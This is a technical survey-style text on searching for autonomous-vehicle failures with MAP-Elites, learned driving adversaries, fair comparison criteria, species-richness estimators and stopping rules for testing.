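A cell can hold a trained adversary instead of a fixed scenario. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) describes MAP-Elites archives in which each cell contains a policy. In driving, the program would run each adversary for several episodes, measure its crashes, and store the adversary in the cell that matches the crashes' descriptors. But an adversary's neural network can have thousands of weights, and small random changes to them rarely improve the adversary.

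Policy-gradient versions of MAP-Elites, such as the one in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), use experience from all the stored policies. The program saves every step of every episode in a shared memory and trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the future reward of each action. It creates some new policies by random variation and others by adjusting a stored policy's weights to increase the reward that the critic predicts.

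A critic that predicts only reward would steer adversaries from every cell towards the same high-reward attack. The grid would keep the old adversaries, but many of the new ones would be wasted. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) addresses this by also giving the critic the desired descriptors, so that the critic can improve a policy without moving it to another cell. It also trains a single policy to reproduce the behaviour of the policies in the grid. For driving, this would be a goal-conditioned adversary with a grid cell as its goal.

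Randomness makes it harder to decide which cell an adversary belongs in. Suppose an adversary hits the ego vehicle at 90° on the left in half of its episodes and at 90° on the right in the other half. Its average impact angle is 0°, so the program would store it as causing frontal crashes, even though it never causes one. To avoid this, the program could assign each crash to a cell separately and store the adversary there with the starting position that led to the crash. Repeating the episode several times would also prevent an adversary from keeping a cell because of one lucky crash.

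No published driving study seems to fill a descriptor grid with reactive adversaries. The closest examples come from games. Fontaine and colleagues filled a grid with neural networks that play the card game Hearthstone in different styles, and scored each network by its win rate over 200 games. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes earlier work that used MAP-Elites to find weaknesses in a trained football-playing agent, and develops a version in which both sides evolve.

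In driving, Qiu and colleagues came closest by training a separate adversary for each of three types of crash, which are in effect three cells chosen by hand. They trained each one for 10 million steps. At that rate, covering CaDRE's 4,000 cells would take 40 billion steps, while a 3×3 grid would take 90 million. Sharing experience through a critic should reduce the number of steps, but nobody seems to have measured by how much in driving, so a tester would do best to start with a small grid.

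### Which stored scenarios to copy

MAP-Elites is equally likely to copy any stored scenario, which seems wasteful if some are much more likely than others to lead to something new. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) reports better results when the search favours scenarios whose earlier copies succeeded. But this information isn't available for a new scenario, which hasn't been copied yet.

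Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, studied whether anything known beforehand can predict which members of an archive will produce lasting offspring. They tested one simulated robot arm and two simulated walking robots, so the results may not carry over to driving. Their archive has no grid and holds a fixed number of members. Whether a member stays depends on its average descriptor distance from the three nearest members that score at least as high. A mild crash would therefore stay if no worse crash was similar to it, and would probably be removed if several were.

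The researchers distinguished offspring that entered the archive from offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. Several signals were related to the two outcomes in opposite ways. The clearest was lineage depth, the number of copying steps between a member and its original random ancestor. Parents with short lineages tended to produce offspring that entered the archive, while parents with long lineages tended to produce offspring that stayed. On one of the walking robots, a parent whose offspring lasted had a longer lineage than a parent whose offspring didn't in about 60 percent of comparisons when the archive had 256 members, and in about 70 percent when it had 4,096.

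Choosing parents by lineage length did not help. With 1,024 members, the QD score was 3.156 million when all parents were equally likely to be chosen, 3.130 million when the search favoured long lineages, and 3.125 million when it favoured short ones. These differences were within the variation between seeds.

Favouring parents with high scores made no real difference when the top-ranked parent was about 7 times as likely to be chosen as the bottom-ranked one. When that ratio was raised to about 22,000, the QD score fell by 43.6 percent in an archive with 1,024 members and by 64.4 percent in one with 4,096. In the larger archive, coverage fell from almost 100 percent to 52 percent, while the best score hardly changed. The search had gone back to improving a few good solutions, much like a collapsed adversary.

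CaDRE's preference for restarting near empty cells is a different kind of bias, and there is only modest evidence that it helps. Huang and colleagues tested it at two temperatures on the lane change. Averaged over all five vehicles, it improved the QD score by 6.8 percent at one temperature and not at all at the other. The largest improvement they report, 33 percent, was for one vehicle at the first of these temperatures. Without the preference, CaDRE's average QD score was still 2.7 times that of the best baseline, so most of its lead came from the rest of the method. Equal restart probabilities are therefore a sensible default, and a tester who wants to use a preference should compare the two on the same simulation budget.

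A tester should also save every valid failure outside the archive. A grid replaces a crash when the search finds a higher-scoring one in the same cell, even if the two have different causes. In an archive like the one Calamita and colleagues used, adding a new member elsewhere can also remove a crash.

### Choosing the descriptors

The descriptors should separate failures that may need different repairs. CaDRE's impact angle partly does this, but its steering descriptor measures how sharply the other car steered, so two crashes with the same angle, timing and mistake by the ego vehicle fill two cells if the other car steered more sharply in one. A descriptor of the ego vehicle's response, such as whether it braked or changed lanes before the impact, would probably be more useful.

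Some descriptors also make failures harder to find. *Quality Diversity* compares two ways of describing a robot's path through a maze. A search that keeps reaching new final positions will eventually find the exit, while a search for new combinations of directions may try every combination without reaching it. Similarly, a driving search can find a near miss at every impact angle without causing a crash. The paper's remedy is to search with both kinds of descriptor. In the MAP-Elites version, the program keeps two grids, takes equal numbers of parents from each, and tries to place every new solution in both. A tester could use one grid for impact angle and time and another for how close the vehicles came and how fast they were approaching.

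Mazouni and colleagues tested four pairs of descriptors on the walking robot. MAP-Elites found 11.5 to 30 percent more failures than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty search, which ignores the score, found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer failures than random testing to 90 percent more. MAP-Elites is therefore less sensitive to a poor choice of descriptors, at least on this task.

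A search can also reveal that a descriptor is missing. Fontaine and Nikolaidis expected the robot arm to fail when the bottles were close together or the person's commands were noisy. It also failed with nearly perfect commands when one bottle stood directly behind the other, because the arm stopped at the nearer one. They traced this to a term in the robot's cost function, and removing it fixed the examples they checked. Neither descriptor measured whether the bottles were in line, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding one that does and searching again. A driving tester can do the same after watching the first set of crashes, but should then compare search methods only on the new grid, since coverage of different grids is not comparable.

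### Too many cells

A grid with many descriptors has too many cells to fill. If each of the eight measures of driving behaviour in *MAPLE* were divided into ten ranges, the grid would have 100 million cells. In a search of 100,000 simulations, two scenarios would then rarely land in the same cell. Almost every scenario would enter the archive without competing against another, and that competition is supposed to produce worse crashes.

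Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up*, fix the number of cells in advance. Their program scatters many random points across the descriptor space, groups them into that number of clusters, and uses the cluster centres to define the cells. Each scenario goes into the cell with the nearest centre. This keeps the archive manageable, but the cells get coarser as descriptors are added. With 1,000 cells and eight descriptors, the resolution is about the same as dividing each descriptor into 2.4 ranges, so one cell can contain very different crashes. For most failure searches, a grid with two or three well-chosen descriptors is easier to fill and interpret.

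### Cells that stay empty

When CaDRE finds no crash in a cell, a near miss there can help a tester judge whether the search missed one or none is possible. Unlike an empty cell, a cell with a near miss shows that the other car can get close at that time and angle, so it is worth searching further.

Simple physics can rule out some cells before the search. Suppose the only oncoming car starts 100 metres away, the two cars have a combined closing speed of 25 m/s, and the oncoming car can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². If the ego vehicle doesn't speed up, a head-on crash cannot happen in the first 3.5 seconds. Huang and colleagues explain some of the gaps in their results similarly. In the turn scene, no other vehicle starts near the front of the ego vehicle, so an early frontal impact is extremely difficult to produce.

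Mouret and Clune measure coverage against the cells that can be filled, which in practice means those that at least one run of any method has filled. Merging the archives for different vehicles gives a better idea of which cells can be filled. CaDRE's average coverage of 0.565 on the turn comes from changing one vehicle at a time, and a cell that a car behind the ego vehicle can't fill may be easy for an oncoming car to fill. The combined coverage of the five vehicles could be much higher, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

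## Judging a comparison and deciding when to stop

Huang and colleagues scored CaDRE on the same grid that it tries to fill. Many claims that one search finds more kinds of failure than another have a similar weakness, which a few checks will usually reveal. Even the better of two searches may have found only a small share of the failure modes, so the tester also has to estimate what is missing before deciding to stop.

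### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two searches meets these conditions:

- Both searches get the same simulation budget, including training.
- Comparisons of diversity use equal numbers of failures from each search.
- The researchers train each adversary several times, with different random seeds.
- A random search takes part.
- Every search uses the same failure detector.
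- The researchers discard invalid failures before they measure diversity.
- At least one measure of diversity is one that no method optimised.

Leaving training episodes out of the count can make a learned adversary look much more efficient than it is. At the rates in Doreste and colleagues' highway tests, a trained adversary causes 95 collisions in 100 test episodes, and random actions cause 39. But each adversary had already trained for 2,000 episodes, and random actions would cause about 819 collisions in 2,100 episodes. The adversary's valid crashes during training should also count, if the researchers saved them.

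Rarefaction, a method from ecology, makes the numbers of failures equal. If a search found n failures, with nᵢ of them in mode i, a random sample of m failures contains on average

Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m)/C(n, m)]

modes, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m failures from n. Suppose a search finds 40 failures in seven modes, split 25, 8, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A random 20 of these failures would contain 4.9 modes on average. Another search that found 20 failures in five modes is therefore about equally varied for its number of failures, although it found two fewer modes.

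The number of training runs limits how small a difference researchers can detect. With four runs per method, a two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below about 0.029, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

A difference in failure detectors alone can put one testing method ahead of another. In the MORLOT replication, random testing caught up with MORLOT once Giamattei and colleagues gave it the collision sensor that MORLOT already used.

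### A learned adversary against cross-entropy search

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of controlling a car that drives ahead of several others. One is an adversary trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. The other is cross-entropy search, the baseline in the earlier comparison with a diffusion sampler. The cars behind use adaptive cruise control and a rule for changing lanes. An attack succeeds if two of those cars come too close to each other while the attacking car keeps a safe distance.

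The researchers used a single-lane platoon and a multi-lane highway. The figures are averages over four repetitions of 1,000 samples each. Lower values are better for discrepancy and dispersion. The last row shows the total simulation time divided by the number of failures.

| | Platoon, cross-entropy | Platoon, learned | Multi-lane, cross-entropy | Multi-lane, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
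| Discrepancy | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Seconds per failure | 6.8 | 70 | 19 | 47 |

Chang and colleagues call the learned adversary more sample-efficient on the multi-lane road, where it found 31 percent more failures than cross-entropy search in the same number of samples. But its simulations took more than three times as long, and in that time cross-entropy search would have found about 385 failures at its average rate. They also do not report how many training steps they used. If the 1,000 samples came after training, each failure the adversary found took even more simulation than the table shows.

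In the platoon, the learned adversary did slightly better on both measures of diversity with a fifth as many failures. Adding failures can never increase dispersion, so comparing equal numbers of failures would preserve or widen its lead on that measure. On the multi-lane road, its dispersion was again slightly better, but its discrepancy was clearly worse. Chang and colleagues conclude that the learned adversary had slightly better coverage, but they support this only with figures from the platoon.

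The difference in dispersion on the multi-lane road is 0.022, less than twice the standard deviation of either method, so with four repetitions it could be due to chance. The other differences in failures and diversity are larger relative to their variation. But it is unclear whether each repetition used a newly trained adversary. If all four used the same one, the standard deviations leave out the differences between training runs. The researchers also say that the learned adversary's failures were more realistic. In the platoon, their measure of unusual driving was 0.88 for the learned adversary and 1.07 for cross-entropy search, a difference well below the standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.77.

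None of these results is a count of failure modes. The platoon features include the time until the collision, which cars collided, and the share of hard accelerations, so an adversary could spread out its failures by accelerating differently before the same kind of crash. The features differ between the two roads, so only figures for the same road are comparable. If the four platoon features each ran from 0 to 1, a single failure in the middle of the space would have a dispersion of 1.0, so both searches probably left large regions empty.

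The comparison meets two of the conditions well, because both searches used the same definition of failure and neither optimised discrepancy or dispersion. It lacks a random baseline and a check that competent drivers could have avoided the crashes. Each search produced more failures per sample than the other on one of the roads, and there is some evidence that the learned adversary's platoon failures were more spread out. To find out which search finds more failure modes, the researchers would need to give both the same total simulation time, group all valid failures by one rule, and compare samples of equal size.

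### Estimating what a search missed

Ecologists use the number of species recorded only once or twice in a survey to estimate how many species the survey missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. In a search for driving failures, each failure corresponds to an animal and each failure mode to a species.

The Good-Turing estimate is the probability that the next failure will belong to a mode that the search has not yet found:

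U = f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of modes with exactly one failure. For the 40 failures above, it is 4/40 = 0.10, so the tester can expect to need about ten more failures to find a new mode. The formula works because a mode with probability p appears exactly once in n failures with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up over all modes gives the expected probability of the modes still unseen after n − 1 failures.

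The Chao1 estimate is the total number of modes. Its bias-corrected form is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)),

where S is the number of modes found and f₂ is the number with exactly two failures. In the example, f₂ is zero, so the estimate is 7 + 0.975 × 12/2 = 12.85, or about 13 modes. Böhme describes Chao1 as a lower bound, because a sample contains little information about modes that are much rarer than those it includes.

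With so few failures, the estimate is also unstable. If the next failure belongs to one of the modes seen once, f₁ falls to 3, f₂ rises to 1, and the estimate drops to 8.5.

Errors in grouping matter just as much. If two of the four single failures belong to the largest mode, the search has found five modes and the Chao1 estimate is 6. A minimum cluster size of three, as in SimFusion's braking scenario, removes every mode with one or two failures, so both formulas imply that nothing is missing. Removing repeats has the opposite effect. If the archive keeps one failure per mode, the Good-Turing estimate is 1 because every mode appears once. The tester should therefore calculate these estimates before removing near-duplicates.

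Both estimates apply only to failures that the search could produce. Böhme compares this limit to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. If the adversary cannot control pedestrians, the estimated 13 modes include no pedestrian crashes.

### When the adversary learns during the search

The formulas assume that failures are independent and that the probability of each mode stays the same. An adversary that learns breaks both assumptions. Suppose it collapses after the first 40 failures and causes 360 more in the largest mode. The Good-Turing estimate falls to 4/400 = 0.01. That may be accurate for the collapsed adversary, but a newly trained one could be far more likely to find a new mode. With a novelty bonus, the estimates can be too high because many modes may appear only once.

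Learning can also make a search suddenly more productive. Böhme ran AFL, a program that generates test inputs and builds on those that reach new parts of the code. After almost six hours, AFL seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 execution paths. It then found many more, reaching 5,392 after a week.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias and develop estimators that allow for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that existing estimators tend to underestimate how much code a test program can reach, possibly because of this bias. They plan to test a proposal that the estimates become reliable once f₁ equals f₂. Even if the proposal is correct, reaching that point would not be a reason to stop testing.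 If all modes were equally likely, f₁ and f₂ would match after about two failures per mode, when about 14 percent of the modes would still be undiscovered.

The simplest remedy is to stop training the adversary and sample its failures from independently drawn starting conditions. The estimates then describe only that version of the adversary, which may already have collapsed.

Treating each training run as one observation is more informative. This works even if the adversary learns within a run, as long as the runs are independent and use the same settings. Suppose ten runs find six modes, and two of these modes appear in only one run each. An eleventh run would find about 2/10 = 0.2 new modes on average. The Chao formula also works with runs in place of failures. If one other mode appeared in exactly two runs, the formula estimates about 6.5 modes in total.

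The tester can also compare an estimate with what the search finds next. Böhme gives a formula for the expected number of new modes in m more failures:

f₀[1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f₀ + f₁))ᵐ],

where f₀ is the estimated number of missing modes. For the first 40 failures, with f₀ = 5.85, it predicts about three new modes in the next 40. If none appears, the search has probably narrowed or the estimate was too high.

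Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose repeating the estimate with observations of a different size, such as 60 minutes of testing instead of 15. A reliable estimate should hardly change. A driving tester could do this by merging training runs into pairs and counting each pair as one observation.

### Planting faults to test the search

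A tester cannot check these estimates directly on a real driving policy, but can check them against planted faults. A colleague adds faults to a copy of the policy, writes a scenario by hand for each one to confirm that the adversary could trigger it, and keeps the list secret until the search ends. Liyanage and colleagues plan a similar check with generated programs. The programs include unreachable code so that an estimator that always predicts full coverage does badly.

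Suppose a search finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones. If the real faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, the search has found about 80 percent of the real faults, which suggests a total of 15. This estimate is rough because with only ten planted faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent, so the total could be anywhere from 12 to 27.

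Planted faults can also reveal mode collapse. The tester runs the search with each fault on its own, then with all of them together. If the search finds every fault separately but only the easiest one when all are present, success with the easy fault has probably stopped it from finding the others. The same result could occur if the easy fault causes a crash before the others can have any effect, so the tester should rule that out first.

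The faults need to vary in difficulty and location. A car that brakes late only after a high-speed lane change is a better test than one that never brakes, which is too easy to crash. Wan and colleagues' faults in Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control are a useful example. Real faults may still be harder to find than any the colleague planted.

### Choosing tests when each one is expensive

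Estimates of missing modes require many failures or many training runs. If tests take place on a slow simulator or a real vehicle, the tester may be able to afford only a few dozen. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, present a method for this situation. It has no learned adversary. Instead, it chooses tests from a collection of scenarios with the help of a proxy, a cheaper system that behaves somewhat like the one under test:

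1. The program runs a few random tests on the system under test and trains a neural network to predict how severely that system will fail.
2. It groups the tested scenarios into clusters and selects candidates that lie far from every cluster or between clusters.
3. It predicts the severity of each candidate, using proxy results to correct the network's prediction, and keeps those above a threshold.
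4. It divides these into as many clusters as there are tests in the next batch and tests the scenario closest to each cluster's centre. It then retrains the network and returns to step 2.

The corrected prediction in step 3 is

network average + β × (proxy average on extra scenarios − proxy average on the same scenarios),

where all the scenarios are similar to the candidate. Suppose the network predicts an average severity of 0.5 for a few of them, and the proxy gives 0.4 for the same scenarios but 0.6 for a larger set. The few scenarios were probably milder than usual for that region. With β = 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.6. The program sets β according to how closely the network's predictions and the proxy's results vary together. If their correlation is ρ, the correction reduces the variance of the prediction by at most ρ².

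Parashar and colleagues tested a driving planner in scenarios from nuPlan. The proxy played back recordings, while in the full simulation the planner's decisions affected what happened next. Each of four runs used 170 full simulations, the first 20 of them random. About 32 percent of the tests produced a failure, defined as a time to collision below 0.3 seconds, compared with 21 to 23 percent for random testing at the thresholds the researchers tried.

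The proxy contributed little to this result. Without it, the share of failures was slightly higher, at 35 percent, and their spread was about the same. The correlation in regions with failures was only about 0.15, so the correction could reduce the variance by at most about 2 percent.

Another experiment, on errors in detecting vehicles in camera images, shows the trade-off between the number of failures found and their variety. Spread, the average squared distance between failures, measures that variety.

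| Version | Tests that failed | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Novelty only | 11% | 0.91 |
| Without clustering in each batch | 22% | 0.58 |
| Without novelty or clustering | 32% | 0.48 |

Choosing tests by predicted severity alone found the most failures, but those failures were the most alike. A collapsed adversary produces the same pattern, although here the program only selects tests.

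In their nuPlan comparison, Parashar and colleagues count the initial tests, include random testing and repeat every method. But they measure spread in the same scenario descriptions that their method uses to choose unfamiliar tests, and they do not compare the number of failure modes. They also ran a small test on an artificial problem with two known, rare failure regions, and the method found both within 40 tests.

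### A stopping rule

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues describe a policy of stopping when the rate of new discoveries falls below a threshold. A collapsed adversary can meet that condition very early. Ecologists often stop when the estimated coverage of a sample, 1 − f₁/n, reaches 99 percent. The collapsed adversary with four modes seen only once among its 400 failures meets that target, even though it has found only seven modes and its Chao1 estimate is 13.

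Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, found the same weakness in simulated species surveys. When very rare species made up little of the community, the 99 percent rule usually stopped before all the target species had been found. They instead limit the probability of the most common species still unseen.

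For driving failures, the simplest version works as follows. If p is the chance that one training run finds a mode, the chance that n independent runs all miss it, (1 − p)ⁿ, is at most exp(−np). With M possible modes, the chance of missing any mode that has a probability of at least ε per run is therefore at most M·exp(−nε). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk α gives the number of runs:

n = ln(M/α)/ε.

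With the 24 categories of ISO 34502 and a 5 percent risk, the tester needs:

| Lowest probability per run that matters (ε) | Runs |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 124 |

M can be guessed high, because doubling it to 48 adds only seven runs at ε = 0.10. But Doreste and colleagues trained each adversary for 2,000 episodes, and at that length 62 runs take 124,000 episodes.

A practical rule has three steps:

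1. Before the search, the tester fixes the validity rules, the grouping rule, the training budget per run, and the values of M, ε and α.
2. The tester completes all n runs and repeats the same search on a copy of the driving policy with planted faults.
3. The tester stops if the search found the planted faults and the expected number of new modes in another run is below a set limit, such as 0.1. Otherwise, the tester changes the reward, the starting states or the type of adversary and begins a new set of runs.

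Fixing n in advance prevents the tester from stopping at a lucky moment. Colombi and colleagues also give tighter bounds that use the results so far. A guarantee for a fixed number of runs may not hold if the tester checks after every run and stops at the first good result. In their simulations, however, the error stayed within the 5 percent limit.

The rule offers little protection against missing modes rarer than ε. If one run in 100 finds a mode, there is a 54 percent chance that 62 runs will all miss it. Such a mode may still be common on real roads, because ε describes only how often training runs find a mode.

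More runs do not help if the search cannot find a mode. The search with Qiu and colleagues' handcrafted reward missed right-lane-change crashes with three seeds, and might still have missed them with 62. The tester can reduce this risk by drawing each run's reward and starting states at random from a list fixed in advance. The runs remain independent, and ε then refers to the whole mix of settings. The list cannot include pedestrians if the simulator has none. After a repair, the tester has to restart the count because the new driving policy may fail in different ways.
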